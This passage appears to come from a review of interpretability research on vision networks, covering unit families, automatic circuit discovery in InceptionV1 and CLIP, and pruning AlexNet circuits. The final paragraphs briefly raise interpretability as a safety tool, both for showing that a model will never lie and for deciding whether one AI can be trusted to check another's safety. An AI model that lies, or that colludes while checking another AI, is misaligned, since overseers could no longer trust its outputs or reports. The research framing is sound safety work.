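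Families can also help predict which images a network will misclassify when a unit is removed. InceptionV1 has separate units for heads facing left and right, so errors on right-facing animals were to be expected when Olah's group removed a right-facing head detector. Accuracy for a whole class would partly hide these errors. If half the photographs of a breed face right, and accuracy falls from 80 to 40 per cent on those but stays at 80 on the rest, accuracy for the breed falls only to 60. Animals facing left should be unaffected, so counting errors on both groups would be a much stronger test than counting them on one.

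### Circuits without families

Automatic methods can find circuits without anyone first deciding what the units detect or which family they belong to. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start with a few dozen images of one thing, such as cars. They score each pair of units in successive layers by multiplying the earlier unit's output by the effect that a small change in that output would have on the later unit. An output of 10 and an effect of 0.5 give a score of 5, and a unit that stays at zero scores 0 however large its weights are. The method then selects a fixed number of units in each layer and keeps revising the selection until the units with the strongest connections to one another remain.

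*Zoom In* had described a car detector in InceptionV1 that combines units for windows, wheels and car bodies. The automatic method recovered all four units from 100 photographs of cars and found others that respond to cars.

Rajaram and colleagues also retrained InceptionV1 on pictures of two objects, such as a sports car and a loafer, with a separate class for each pair. They then cut the connections through the circuit for sports cars. When shown a sports car with a loafer, the network became about equally likely to choose any class that included a loafer, so it apparently still recognized the loafer but not the car.

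When they instead chose units by the size of their weights, cutting the connections had a negligible effect, as it had with randomly chosen units. Reading circuits from the largest weights, as researchers did for curves, can therefore mislead. A large weight has no effect on images that leave the earlier unit at zero. However, the experiment covered only the last three layers, and evidence from drawn stimuli and the handmade network also supports the curve circuit.

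Their method can be useful even if nobody studies the circuit further. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, often misread photographs of traffic lights with the wrong colour written on them. Removing a circuit for text raised its accuracy on these images from 3 to 87 per cent. The method's main limitation is that the user has to set the number of units per layer in advance.

Pruning can reduce a circuit's size further. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* describes a unit in AlexNet's third convolutional layer that depended on 12,864 kernels, the grids of weights between pairs of units. Keeping only 13 of them produced responses highly correlated with the originals. These 13 kernels showed that the unit mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of the centre, although its feature visualization suggests something far more complex.

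That is nearly a 1,000-fold reduction, but it is not comparable with the 50-fold estimate for curves, because pruning deletes connections that one unit can do without, while equivariance lets a researcher describe repeated connections once. The pruned unit is also unusually simple, and many others change much more when pruned this severely. A researcher could combine the two methods by pruning one member of a family and using equivariance to extend the result to the others.

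Automatic methods can miss the relation between family members. In AlexNet's circle detector, the subcircuits for arcs at two different angles shared less than 10 per cent of their kernels. Rotated copies of one circuit would also share few kernels, because an arch and a right-bulging curve depend on different early units, so a low overlap doesn't mean that two circuits are unrelated. To recognise the copies, a researcher has to match each early unit with its rotated partner before comparing the circuits.

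Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, pruned AlexNet to find a circuit for each of its 1,000 output categories. They measured how well each circuit could replace the original category unit. A median of 5 per cent of the connections was enough for 85 per cent of the original score. Scores peaked at a median of 188 per cent of the original, with 13.3 per cent of the connections. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between categories. If so, a circuit that scores well on this measure may leave out part of what the network does. Similarly, the toy curve detector without its negative weights still responds to arches, but it also responds to cross-hatching.

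Polysemantic units are another obstacle, especially in later layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* therefore traces features instead of units. Its method removes one feature's pattern of activity, finds the pattern in the next layer that changes most, and matches that pattern to the most similar feature there. One circuit leads from a feature for animal faces in mixed4c to features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs. Fel and colleagues' 2026 block-sparse method can find a family automatically, but it only groups features and does not trace how the network builds them.

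### The aim of explaining a whole network

In the 2020 talk, Olah said that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network, and challenged researchers to fully understand one, with InceptionV1 as the obvious candidate. By 2023 the problem had grown, because large language models have millions of units and probably many more features. *Interpretability Dreams* describes families as one of the biggest hopes for understanding these models. A large database can be understandable if it has a clear structure, and families might give a network's features such a structure.

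Language models provide some evidence for this. They appear to contain units for a particular piece of text in a particular language, which form a simple family with two variables, the text and the language. But Olah calls these ideas extremely speculative and notes that superposition has made similar structure much harder to find in language models than in vision networks. He also considers having AI systems do the analysis, but asks whether people could trust one AI system to check the safety of another.

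In the essay, Olah wants a complete explanation mainly for safety, for example to establish that a model will never lie. Machine learning researchers normally measure average behaviour, which can't rule out rare failures or failures in unfamiliar situations. A complete set of features might help, because researchers could go through them one by one and, in some sense, cover everything the model does. Olah thinks this might be possible if researchers can solve superposition and extend their methods to very large models, but sees a significant chance that it won't work.
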